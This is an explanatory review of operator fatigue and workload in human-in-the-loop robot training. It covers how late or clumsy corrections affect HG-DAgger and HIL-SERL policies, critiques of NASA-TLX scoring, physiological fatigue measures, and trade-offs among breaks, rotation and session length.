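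*I3L* reports these rates as cumulative averages over all the rounds so far, which could also hide a late change. One operator's rate went from 16.4 percent after the first round to 14.7 percent after the third. If the rates in the separate rounds were 16.4, 13.4 and 14.3 percent, the cumulative figures would fall steadily, from 16.4 to 14.9 to 14.7, even though the operator intervened more in the third round than in the second. A laboratory that wants to detect fatigue should report the rate for each round separately, or better, for each half-hour.

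### How an operator's error reaches the policy

A tired operator can miss a takeover, take over late or steer badly afterwards. How these errors harm the policy depends on whether it imitates the corrections, as in HG-DAgger, or learns from what happened after each action, as in HIL-SERL.

If the operator misses a takeover, the failure goes uncorrected. HG-DAgger saves only the expert's actions, so it gains nothing from that attempt and the policy is likely to repeat the mistake. HIL-SERL can use the failed attempt, because the missing reward is evidence that those actions do not work. But it gets no example of what would have worked, and a robot may need many attempts to find that by chance. An occasional missed takeover does little harm, and Zhao and colleagues deliberately let some failures run to the end.

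If a robot acts ten times a second and the operator takes over two seconds late, the record gains 20 failing steps. HG-DAgger doesn't copy these steps because it learns only from the operator's actions, but its examples begin 20 steps too late. For example, the policy learns how to pull a jammed plug out of a socket but not how to avoid jamming it.

When a robot learns from experience, an operator's rescue can make the mistake that preceded it look good. Suppose the operator takes over 20 steps after a mistake and needs 40 more steps to finish the task, which earns a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a simple learner that credits every step with the reward that followed it would value the position at the takeover at 0.67 and the position at the mistake at 0.55, even though the attempt would have earned nothing without the operator. HIL-SERL's estimates depend on what the current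 policy would do next, so the false credit builds up only as the policy learns to perform the rescue itself, and by then some of the credit is deserved.

Researchers have several ways to limit the harm from late takeovers. RLIF gives the robot a penalty just before each takeover. If the operator is two seconds late, the penalty falls two seconds after the mistake, and the algorithm must trace it back to the earlier action that caused the mistake. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the policy a bonus for the steps in a correction, and keep two estimates of value so that the bonus does not spread to the failing steps before the correction. When they used a single estimate in simulation, the policy got worse as they increased the bonus.

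*ROVE* penalizes each step by 1 and needing a rescue by 500, so 20 extra failing steps matter little compared with the rescue. It applies the large penalty after the operator's initial hesitation. When the researchers applied it at the takeover instead, the success rate at wiping marks off a whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 percent. (The published table gives a drop of 30 points, but half of that comes from another change to the settings.) With 20 trials per policy, that is 13 successes against 10, which could easily be chance. It is still plausible that applying the penalty after the hesitation helps, because the hesitation would otherwise count as part of a successful recovery. If tired operators hesitate for longer, more hesitation will end up in the data.

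Clumsy corrections matter most when a method imitates the operator, because the robot learns to copy every detour. In the *ROVE* experiments, training on operators' corrections with HG-DAgger made the policy worse at both tasks, and it often hesitated. *ROVE*'s own method used the same kind of data but favoured actions that seemed to lead to progress. Over three rounds, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

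| Operator's error | Policy imitates corrections | Policy learns from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Missed takeover | Gets no example of how to avoid the failure | Learns that the attempt failed, but not what would have worked |
| Late takeover | Learns to recover from a worse position | Stores extra failing steps, which a successful rescue may make look good |
| Clumsy correction | Copies the clumsiness | Can find a better route, but may need much more practice |

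The quality of corrections still matters when a robot learns from experience. HIL-SERL draws half of every training batch from the store of demonstrations and corrections. If that store holds 4,000 steps and the robot's own record holds 36,000, the learner samples each step of a correction nine times as often as each step the robot took by itself. A clumsy correction therefore affects training much more than its length suggests.

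Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how a supervisor's skill affects learning by replacing the person with simulated supervisors of varying skill. With a perfect supervisor, most methods learned quickly and imitation did about as well as the rest. The policies got worse as the supervisor did, though the team's own method suffered least. They also had four people train robots with six methods on two simulated tasks. HG-DAgger learned something useful, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

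At ten steps a second, 12,000 steps take only 20 minutes, but Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for one to two and a half hours per task. A method that can overcome poor corrections may therefore need a longer session to do so, which gives the operator more time to tire. A laboratory with short sessions and careful operators might do better with imitation.

### When the robot copies a detour

The AgiBot team measured how much of an operator's clumsiness a policy retains. It trained four policies to pick up and place a block with one arm and then the other. Each learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 had been replaced with ones containing pauses and detours. In those flawed demonstrations, the robot's wrists travelled 33 percent further on average, and the movement was much jerkier.

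| Demonstrations with detours | Wrist path in the demonstrations | Wrist path of the trained policy | Policy's time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

Between the first row and the last, the policy's path length grew by about 90 percent as much as the demonstrations' did, but its jerkiness grew by only 45 percent as much. The policy smoothed out some of the rough movement but kept most of the extra path length. This suggests that a laboratory should worry less about jerky movements than about unnecessary ones, although jerkier demonstrations may be a useful sign that something is wrong.

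Detours affected completion time more than path length. When a fifth of the demonstrations had detours, the policy took 13 percent longer to finish, close to half of the slowdown when 80 percent had them. If this holds more generally, a few hours of poor demonstrations could noticeably slow a policy that otherwise learned from good data. But the team warns that some of its data-quality experiments rely on a single training run, and the middle rows of the table could shift if it trained the policies again.

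These were demonstrations of a whole task, and the policy imitated all of them, so the result applies most directly to methods such as HG-DAgger, which also learn by imitation. If a policy also learns from its own attempts, and earlier rewards count for more, training favors dropping the detour. Corrections are also usually only part of the data, so other examples can reduce the effect of a detour in one of them.

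A success label would not have revealed the problem, because the robot can finish the task despite the detour. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot handed over an object and dropped it in the right bin. Both arms were stretched almost to their limits during the handover, and one arm hovered afterwards before returning to rest. Anyone who checked only whether the object reached the bin would have kept this attempt as a good example.

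The AgiBot team attributes the detours to the equipment, including joint limits, awkward controls and video delay, and did not show that tiredness caused them. In another of its tests, operators took about 13 seconds to move a simulated robot hand to a two-centimetre target. With an added delay of 200 milliseconds, they took about 26 seconds because they overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected themselves. A slow video link could therefore easily make a rested operator look exhausted.

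Because the equipment usually stays the same throughout a session, the timing of detours helps to show whether tiredness is causing them. If an operator makes as many detours in the first half-hour as in the last, the cause is more likely to be the controls or the operator's skill, and rest will not fix either. If detours increase over the session while the failures remain equally difficult, tiredness becomes a better explanation. Some of these detours will already be in the training data, but they are timestamped, so the laboratory can check whether the policy improves when trained without the session's last hour.

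## How are workload and fatigue measured during robot supervision?

Researchers usually ask operators how hard the work felt and how tired they were, because timestamps can show when steering got worse but not either of these. Most researchers who study people steering robots use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a workload questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has no questions about tiredness or sleepiness.

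### How NASA-TLX works

Sandra Hart developed the questionnaire at NASA's Ames Research Center and published it with Lowell Staveland in 1988. (She is not the Hart who ran the four-hour drone experiment.) People rate a task on six scales, each with 21 marks, which researchers often convert to a score from 0 to 100. In the original version, they then compare the scales in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15.

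Suppose an operator has just spent half an hour correcting a robot that plugs in connectors.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Bodily exertion | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Performance | Success, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
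| Effort | How hard they had to work | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 840 |

There are two ways to turn these answers into one score:

weighted score = Σ(weight × rating) / 15 = 840 / 15 = 56

raw score = Σ(rating) / 6 = 270 / 6 = 45

The same answers give weighted and raw scores 11 points apart, so one laboratory's weighted score is not comparable with another's raw score. Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down the Barriers*, note that researchers often prefer the raw version because it is easier to carry out and analyse. Some researchers add up the six ratings instead of averaging them, and others analyse each scale separately.

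Weights can also hide a change that matters in a long session. If this operator's hand starts to ache and their physical demand rating rises from 20 to 80, the raw score rises from 45 to 55. The weighted score stays at 56 unless the operator repeats the paired comparisons, because physical demand had a weight of zero. A laboratory that collects the weights only at the start could therefore miss the soreness.

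The raw score can miss changes too. Two hours later, the policy rarely fails and the operator is bored. They might give 40 for mental demand, 10 each for physical and temporal demand, 50 for performance and, because it is hard to keep watching, 80 each for effort and frustration. Those ratings also average 45, although the operator has gone from demanding work to a state much closer to passive fatigue.

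### Can six ratings make one number?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to combining the ratings at all. An operator who rates one task 40 and another 60 found the second more demanding, but the step from 40 to 60 may feel smaller to them than the step from 60 to 80. Averaging treats these steps as equal and assumes that a ten-point drop in frustration can offset a ten-point rise in physical demand.

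For example, suppose an operator rates watching 30 for mental demand and 60 for frustration, and steering 50 for both. The averages are 45 and 50, so steering appears to be more work. But if the operator's 60 really represents about 75, watching averages 52.5 and appears to be more work, even though the order of the ratings hasn't changed. The paired comparisons don't solve this problem, because they record which scale the operator thought mattered more but not by how much. Bolton and his co-authors recommend analysing the six scales separately.

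The usual defence is that researchers seldom need to know exactly how much workload a task causes, only whether the same people find one version of it harder than another. An imperfect scale can often detect that if people use it the same way both times. This defence is reasonable when the six scales broadly agree, but when they disagree, the total depends on how much each scale counts, and Bolton and his co-authors object to that.

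In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019), 54 people steered robot arms over the internet by moving a smartphone in the air. They used the arms to search a bin for objects, stack cups and bowls into a tower, and flatten laundry. At the end of the study, they rated the tasks on 21-point scales.

| Scale | Object search | Tower | Laundry |
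|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 12.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Physical demand | 11.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Temporal demand | 6.0 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Performance | 6.3 | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Effort | 10.8 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| Frustration | 7.5 | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Sum | 53.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

The tower scored highest on every scale, so it ranks first however the scales are weighted. This ranking still assumes equal steps between ratings, because each score is an average across people. The order of the other two tasks is much less certain. Object search has a slightly higher sum, but people felt more hurried and less successful with the laundry. The sums look like scores out of 100, but each is the total of six ratings on a scale that goes up to 21. The average rating is 12.8 for the tower, 9.0 for object search and 8.6 for the laundry.

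These people were demonstrating whole tasks, with no policy to watch or correct. The group collected over 111 hours of data in a week, about two hours per person. A single form at the end cannot show how workload changed during that time. Someone whose workload climbed from 30 to 70 and someone who stayed at 50 might both answer 50. People may also best remember the last few minutes or the worst ones.

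### What do the ratings show about correcting robots?

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, used NASA-TLX to compare two ways of correcting a robot arm. With HG-DAgger, the operator has full control during a correction. With BlenDAgger, the operator still decides when to step in, but the policy keeps a share of the control:

executed action = (1 − α) × (operator's action) + α × (policy's action)

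The policy's share, α, shrinks when the policy's output is uncertain, when its action differs from the operator's, or when the operator pushes the controller harder. It averaged 0.57 in the user study, so the policy supplied slightly more than half of the movement.

Fourteen people with little experience of robots used both methods in a two-hour session. Half of them had the robot put a can in a cupboard, and the other half had it scoop almonds into a bag. Each person completed four sets of five attempts, one set for each combination of the two methods and two versions of the policy, and filled in the weighted NASA-TLX after every set.

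Smith and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 3 means the data are three times as likely if the methods differ as if they don't. Values above 3 count as evidence of a difference, values below 1/3 count as evidence against one, and values in between are inconclusive.

| Measure | Bayes factor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the task | 13.32 | Faster with BlenDAgger |
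| Steps spent correcting | 20.48 | Fewer with BlenDAgger |
| Workload (weighted NASA-TLX) | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| Knowing when to correct | 0.43 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to intervene | 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling that the robot helped | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

Only the smoothness result supports Smith and colleagues' claim that BlenDAgger has no effect on subjective perceptions. The workload data are about 1.9 times as likely if the methods are equal as if they differ. Someone who began with even odds would now put the probability of equality at about 65 percent, so there could easily be a difference that 14 people were too few to reveal.

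People's perceptions also differed from what the robot recorded. Transfers of control were smoother with BlenDAgger, but participants did not perceive the corrections as smoother. Audonnet and colleagues similarly found no link between frustration and performance in people who stacked cubes with a remote-controlled arm for ten minutes. Ratings therefore cannot replace measurements of the corrections, or vice versa.

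The BlenDAgger study lasted long enough for people to tire, but its comparison of methods cannot show whether they did, because Smith and colleagues varied which method came first (counterbalancing). Suppose the two methods are equally demanding, but workload rises by five points with each set, from 40 in the first to 55 in the fourth. Someone who uses BlenDAgger for the first two sets and HG-DAgger for the last two gives them average ratings of 42.5 and 52.5. Someone who starts with HG-DAgger does the reverse. Across both people, each method averages 47.5, so the 15-point rise does not appear in the comparison.

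Counterbalancing keeps the second method from looking worse simply because people were more tired. To study how fatigue rises, the researchers could group the same ratings by set number instead of by method. They would also have to allow for which policy each person was correcting, because the better-trained one may have needed less help.

### Which measures can follow a session?

To detect a change in workload or fatigue, researchers have to measure more than once without disturbing the work too much. The methods differ in what they detect and in how much effort they require from the operator. The last column of the table is based mainly on an experiment with train drivers.

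| Measure | What it can detect | Burden on the operator | Outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated short ratings | How sleepy or loaded the operator feels | A few seconds each time | All 6 drivers on a real track gave ratings |
| Psychomotor vigilance task | Slow or missed responses to a simple signal | Supervision stops for several minutes | Easy to run between jobs, but not during one |
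| Secondary task | Attention left over from the main job | Competes with watching and steering | Usable data from 3 of 6 drivers |
| Eye tracking | Where the operator looks, blinks, pupil size | Glasses can be uncomfortable | Usable blink data from 3 of 6 drivers |
| Heart rate and breathing | Changes in bodily arousal | A chest strap and a belt | Usable data from 5 and 6 of 6 drivers |
| EEG | Brain activity linked to alertness | A cap of electrodes | Data from all 6 drivers, but no clear sign of fatigue |

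In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested nearly all of these on 20 professional drivers, 14 in a simulator and 6 on a railway line closed to other trains. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task, and then drove for another 15 minutes. In the memory task, they listened to a series of numbers and typed either the current number or the one they had heard one, two or three places earlier.

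The drivers also rated their sleepiness four times on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a single question with nine possible answers. The average rose from 3.2 to 5.5 in the simulator and from 2.2 to 3.3 on the real line. A robot operator could answer such a question during a reset, but being asked may make a drowsy person more alert. The question covers only sleepiness, so a bored operator who is wide awake might give the same low answer all afternoon.

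### Do people slow down when they feel tired?

The train drivers had to sound the horn when they saw an orange target beside the track. They felt sleepier on the second drive but responded faster. Their average response time fell from 4.5 to 3.7 seconds in the simulator, and from 11.7 to 3.5 seconds among the three drivers with usable data on the real line. Bosch and colleagues think practice is the most likely explanation. The drivers may also have tried harder because they noticed they were tired.

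A secondary task like this one can therefore give misleading results unless operators practise it thoroughly beforehand. Too much practice is also a problem, because responses can become automatic. Train drivers, for example, regularly operate a dead man's handle to confirm that they are awake, and can keep doing so even when they are paying little attention. In the simulator, the number of missed responses hardly changed between the two drives.

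Robot operators can't easily press another button with the hand that is on the SpaceMouse. A foot pedal would solve that, but frequent signals could still keep operators alert, as they may have done in the driving experiments.

Operators pause supervision to take the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), so the two don't compete. They watch a screen and respond as fast as possible whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals. Prendez's University of Washington dissertation, *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (2026), lists response time and its variability among the usual signs of falling vigilance. Variability is especially useful when a person's attention comes and goes. If nine responses take 0.3 seconds and a tenth takes 1.3, the average rises only to 0.4 seconds, but the spread increases sharply.

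The standard PVT takes ten minutes, though shorter versions exist. A ten-minute test after every half-hour of supervision would take up a quarter of the operator's day and would also serve as a break from the robot. Since the PVT tests quick reactions and not judgement, it is probably most useful before a session, to identify an operator who has slept badly.

### What can the body reveal?

Sensors can record continuously without the operator having to do anything. Bosch and colleagues recommend starting with two of them to monitor train drivers, a chest strap that measures heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats changes from one beat to the next) and a belt that measures breathing. Heart rate variability was higher and breathing was slower on the second drive, both in the simulator and on the real line, as one would expect if people had become less alert.

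The evidence for that recommendation is weak, since none of the experiment's statistical tests showed a significant change. The tests on the real line had almost no chance of doing so, because with five drivers the smallest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can produce is 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction. The experiment also had no group that only rested for an hour between drives. People who have sat for 90 minutes and got used to the sensors may breathe more slowly whether or not they are tired.

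It is unclear whether heart rate variability should rise or fall as vigilance declines. Prendez cites one study that linked greater variability to lower vigilance and another that linked it to higher vigilance. Steering a robot in the laboratory would make the readings harder to interpret, because the body responds to effort and excitement as well as to fatigue. A fair comparison would use periods of quiet watching from early and late in the session, each starting at least a few minutes after the last correction.

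EEG records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Bosch and colleagues expected three kinds of brain wave to strengthen with fatigue, but they weakened in five of the six comparisons, sometimes only slightly. EEG can follow changes from second to second, but the patterns that indicate fatigue in one task may not do so in another. Kamrud and colleagues' work on models that transfer between people and tasks addresses this difficulty. EEG would be a lot of trouble for most robot laboratories, which could not yet interpret the signal.

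Eye tracking records where the operator is looking as well as possible signs of fatigue. Prendez lists slower and shorter eye movements, longer fixations and smaller pupils among the signs that vigilance is falling. Pupils also shrink in brighter light, so a brighter camera image could make an operator appear tired. The train drivers' blink duration was almost identical on their two drives, and they rated the eye-tracking glasses the least comfortable of the sensors, at 3.6 out of 5. A tracker mounted below the screen would remove the need for glasses, but only for operators who watch the robot through cameras.

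The most reliable sensor may be whichever one a laboratory can keep running. On the railway, vibration interrupted USB connections, and several sensors competed for the same Bluetooth capacity. A tabletop robot vibrates less than a train, but its cameras and controls already send a lot of data to the computers the sensors use. Data gaps could also cluster at busy moments and bias the comparison.

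Combining measures may work better than relying on one. In Prendez's healthcare study, people did the PVT and read electrocardiograms. The best predictions of their vigilance combined information about how they had slept and the conditions around them with sensor data on heart rate, skin temperature, sweating and eye movements. In a separate driving experiment, continuous records of how people drove worked well in place of sensors on the body. Robot laboratories already have similar records of every push on a SpaceMouse, and they could add a question about the previous night's sleep with almost no extra effort.

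### Can operators explain their own attention?

An eye tracker can record that an operator looked away from a robot, but not why. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) presents a tool that asks people afterwards to explain where they looked. Twelve people who were not professional robot operators watched eight minutes of recordings of two robots, each filmed from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. They could not take control of the robots.

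Attune then selected moments from the last five minutes when a person's gaze had moved from one camera view to another and rested on each for at least a tenth of a second. The person replayed each moment and explained why they had left the first view and why they had gone to the second. They also marked whether the shift was deliberate or a reaction to something they saw, and rated how clearly they remembered it. A language model grouped the explanations into patterns and suggested explanations for other shifts, which the person could accept, correct or reject.

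To find out which robot movements attracted attention, Zhou and colleagues took each movement's share of gaze shifts between the two robots and divided it by that movement's share of the time. A movement that took up 10 percent of the time but drew 20 percent of the gaze shifts would score 2. Precise arm and gripper movements scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1.

One of Attune's participants reported getting bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have found a new object. In a real session with two robots, this boredom could delay a takeover, because the robot that has stopped may be the one that needs help. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over after a robot had stalled, but those people were watching only one robot.

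The experiment was too short to test fatigue. Participants also had to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which probably prevented some of the boredom that builds up in ordinary supervision and may have changed where they looked. Their explanations may also be unreliable, since one participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had created a false memory. That risk would increase after three hours, so a laboratory would do better to collect explanations for a few minutes at the end of each hour. If operators increasingly said they had looked away because nothing was happening, underload would be a more likely explanation than tired eyes.

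Some participants worried about privacy, and Zhou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor workers. They recommend clear limits on who can see the data, how they can use it and how long they can keep it. The same concern applies to heart rate and sleepiness ratings. It affects people's rights and also the accuracy of the measurements, since an operator who expects to lose shifts after admitting to tiredness has a good reason to report feeling fine.

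### What should a laboratory record as a minimum?

A laboratory can learn a good deal without any body sensors if it keeps five kinds of record.

| Record | What to write down | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | For every attempt, the minutes since the session began and since the last break, plus the version of the policy | Treating the robot's improvement as a change in the operator |
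| Failures that needed help | Every such failure, whether or not the operator took over | Counting only the failures that the operator caught |
| Takeover delay | The time from an agreed starting point for each kind of failure, or "no takeover" | Reporting a good average that leaves out the misses |
| Correction quality | Steps taken, and whether the robot ended closer to the goal | Accepting a long detour because the attempt succeeded |
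| Breaks | Start, end, and what the operator did | Counting other work as rest |

Only the second record needs much human judgement. Someone has to watch the recordings and decide whether the robot could have recovered alone, preferably without knowing which part of the session each one comes from. Late in training this takes little time. In the earlier example of a robot that failed nine times in its last hour, the reviewer would watch about six takeovers and three missed failures, plus any takeovers that were not needed. The first hour produced more than a hundred failures, so a random sample of 20 or 30 would be enough. But the six takeovers in the last hour are too few to reveal a change in delay, so a laboratory would have to pool about ten such hours to collect 60.

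The reviewer also needs to know when the operator waited on purpose, as Zhao and colleagues' written procedure sometimes requires. A key for marking deliberate waits would identify most of them, though a busy operator may forget to press it.

To measure correction quality, a laboratory with a good reference policy can use the progress score from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Other laboratories can ask the reviewer whether the correction left the robot in a better position, which is cruder but would still catch corrections that made things worse.

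Breaks are the easiest of the five to record badly. An operator who spends ten minutes relabelling attempts stops watching the robot but still concentrates on a screen, while one who resets a scene by hand can stand up and move. If both are logged as breaks, nobody can later tell which kind helped.

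## Do breaks, rotation and shorter sessions help?

Switching an operator from supervision to relabelling attempts works as a break only if attention can recover through a change of activity, without rest. Psychologists have compared rest with a change of activity, mostly in laboratory tasks lasting between a few minutes and an hour.

### Rest or a change of task?

Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a break between two half-hour watches. Ariga and Lleras proposed in *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused* (2011) that a momentary diversion is enough. They think the goal of a long task fades from a person's mind, much as an unchanging sight does, and that briefly dropping the goal and returning to it prevents this.

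The University of Illinois paper *Give Me a Break* (2011) describes an experiment in which 84 people in four groups did a repetitive task for about an hour. One group memorised some digits and was briefly interrupted twice during the task to recall them. The interruptions added mental work, yet this was the only group whose performance didn't drop. People who memorised the digits but recalled them only at the end got steadily worse. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small decline in the interrupted group.

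Helton and Russell argued in 2012 that brief mental breaks may not keep people focused. *Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) describes two much larger experiments they ran later. In the larger one, 521 students watched a small oval flash up every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key if it was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. After three and a half minutes, they spent 1.76 minutes on one of five activities and then watched the ovals for another 1.76 minutes. The table compares their performance just before and just after the interruption. A′ measures sensitivity, like d′, but runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

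| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, with a countdown | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering positions | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| Watching the ovals without a break | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Only the rested group improved significantly on both measures. Average sensitivity had fallen from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption, and the rested group scored 0.913 afterwards, so less than two minutes of rest reversed the decline. That group finished about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than those who had no break.

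Helton and Russell interpret the results as support for the theory that monitoring drains mental resources. Only two of the 120 possible orders of the five activities were consistent with the theory, and the observed order was one of those two on each measure. Helton and Russell put the probability of a chance match at 1.7 percent per measure. But almost anyone would expect rest to come first and uninterrupted work last. That leaves six possible orders for the other three activities, so the probability of a chance match is one in three. Higher sensitivity after a rest could also mean that people looked away less often.

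Switching to a different task can help, but probably less than resting, especially if the new task makes similar demands. Relabelling robot attempts on a screen, for example, is quite similar to supervising them. In the smaller experiment, with 266 students, switching to the letter-watching task reduced sensitivity as much as continuing with the ovals did, while rest improved it. *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) reports benefits from both rest and other tasks.

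People also need to know when the break will end. Helton and Russell displayed the remaining break time to the rested group because waiting for an unannounced restart can itself become a vigilance task. For this reason, telling operators to take a break until the robot is ready may be poor advice.

### How long does the benefit last?

Helton and Russell tested people for less than two minutes after the rest, so their results don't show how long the benefit lasted. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* followed people for longer and found that a 15-minute rest in the middle of a task made responses faster immediately afterwards, but found no significant recovery by the end of the session. Exercise had a similar immediate effect.

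An earlier experiment found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest, although Helton and Russell's students recovered in less than two minutes. Those students had worked for only three and a half minutes, so they may have had less to recover from. Lim and Kwok compared breaks of three lengths and found that longer breaks restored performance more, but that performance then declined more steeply.

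A break can also be too long. In *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022) describe "restart costs", the extra time or errors when people return to a task after a long interruption. They also review evidence that performance often drops after lunch, particularly after a heavy meal. The operators of the 96 robots had lunch as their only scheduled break. A second break in the afternoon would probably have helped them more than a longer lunch.

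### Limits in other monitoring jobs

*Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of scheduling research, concludes that controllers need a break after every two hours of continuous work. It also cites two studies by Tucker and colleagues in which a break improved attention only for the first half-hour back at work. If that is right, a controller who works for two hours between breaks gets no benefit from the last break during the final 90 minutes.

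The vigilance decrement does not justify a two-hour limit, since most of the decrement appears within 35 minutes in Teichner's laboratory data. Two hours may still be a sensible maximum, because breaks also relieve hunger, discomfort and other kinds of tiredness. The review found no consistent evidence on when breaks should happen or how long they should last, and suggests that the best schedule depends on the work.

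Sharpe and colleagues write that human-factors researchers have not agreed on a maximum time for continuous monitoring that is based on vigilance experiments, partly because regulators and professional bodies have not systematically used that research in their scheduling guidance. A limit in one industry is therefore weak evidence for a limit in another.

Two jobs in which attention fades equally fast could still need different session limits if one is harder to hand over. An airport X-ray screener judges each bag separately, so a colleague can take over between bags. An air traffic controller has to remember where many aircraft are heading, and a replacement must learn all of this first, so frequent rotation is more disruptive. Robot supervision falls somewhere between the two. Each attempt starts with a fresh scene, but an experienced operator knows which mistakes the policy tends to recover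 from.

### What does a rest schedule have to balance?

To plan breaks, a laboratory needs to know how fast performance declines, how fast it recovers and what a handover costs. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, built a model that covers some of this. A drone collects evidence from several regions, and an operator decides whether anything is wrong in each one. Software suggests how long to spend on each decision and when to rest, based on the operator's utilisation, u, a running measure of how busy they have been:

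du/dt = (b − u) / τ

Here b is 1 while the operator is busy and 0 while they are idle, and τ sets how quickly u changes. During continuous work u climbs towards 1, and during rest it falls towards 0. The rest needed to bring u down to a target is

rest time = τ × ln(u / target)

In their example, τ is 100 time units, and the software starts a rest when u rises above 0.85 and ends it when u falls to 0.7. The rest lasts 100 × ln(0.85 / 0.7), or about 19 units. After about 69 units of continuous work, u is back at 0.85, so the operator rests for a little over a fifth of the time.

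The result is sensitive to the target utilisation. The target should be the level at which operators start new tasks fastest, but the example uses 0.7, while its own formula for starting delay gives about 0.59. Resting until u reached 0.59 would take 37 units, nearly twice as long. Srivastava and colleagues ran the schedule only in simulation, so it remains unclear which target would suit real operators.

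The model treats fatigue separately. Alertness falls while a person is awake and recovers only during sleep. With the default settings, three hours awake use up about 3 percent of the alertness reserve, whether or not the person is watching a robot. The model therefore has no vigilance decrement that a short break could reverse. It also omits the disruption a handover causes, although its operators gradually forget what they concluded about a region.

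Another problem in applying the model to robot supervision is deciding whether watching counts as being busy. If only steering counts, a quiet hour is treated as a long rest, and the model implies that the operator should get more work. If watching counts too, the same hour pushes u above 0.85, which implies that the operator needs a break. Schumann and colleagues do not regard waiting as rest if it requires vigilance, which favours counting watching as work.

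A simpler calculation shows why the time lost to each handover matters. Suppose an operator misses 5 percent of failures at the start of each watch, and that this share rises steadily to 15 percent over 30 minutes and then stays there. The loss of ten percentage points is similar to the average in Teichner's data. Suppose also that each break restores the operator completely and that the robot fails 100 times per hour of running. The last three columns give the number of failures corrected per hour of total time, including the time when the robot stands still.

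| Length of watch | Average share missed | Robot stops for 6 min | Operators swap, 1 min lost | Operators swap, 3 min lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 7.5% | 66.1 | 86.7 | 77.1 |
| 30 min | 10.0% | 75.0 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| 60 min | 12.5% | 79.5 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| 120 min | 13.8% | 82.1 | 85.5 | 84.1 |

If the robot stops while the operator rests for five minutes and takes a minute to settle back in, frequent breaks reduce the number of corrections, because the lost running time outweighs the gain in attention. They still reduce the share of failures missed, which matters more if a missed failure could cause damage. If two operators can swap in one minute, half-hour watches do slightly better than other lengths, but if the swap takes three minutes, longer watches do better again.

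These figures depend most on the assumed ten-point loss. An operator whose performance kept falling for three hours, as the surgeons' did, would gain much more from breaks. The calculation also leaves out the quality of corrections, which may decline as an operator tires, even if they still notice every failure.

### Can the robot wait?

Unlike road traffic or aircraft, a tabletop robot can stop while its operator takes a break. Once the scene has been reset, the operator can leave without a replacement and won't miss any failures. HIL-SERL learns from stored attempts, so the software could probably keep improving the policy for a few minutes while the arm stands still. The policy would then be slightly different when the operator returned, so they should watch a few attempts before relying on their old expectations.

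The robot could also practise alone during the break. With a fifteen-second cycle, it would make 20 attempts in five minutes, which would be useful to HIL-SERL but not to HG-DAgger. Practising alone is sensible only if the scene resets itself and a failure can't injure anyone or break anything. A robot that started jamming plugs could damage several before the operator returned.

### What does a change of operator cost?

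Rotation keeps the robot running under supervision, but the new operator may correct it differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that operators differ in skill, so a rested but less skilled one could make the data worse. Two skilled operators can also use different techniques. If one always grasps a part from the left and the other from the right, a policy trained to imitate both may not select either grasp reliably.

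An operator who has not seen the policy recover from clumsy grasps may also take over too soon, like the novices in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues. An operator who follows the written procedure of Zhao and colleagues needs to know where the robot last went wrong and how many times in a row it has failed. A short handover note could list these, along with the mistakes the policy usually recovers from. The two operators could also watch a few attempts together.

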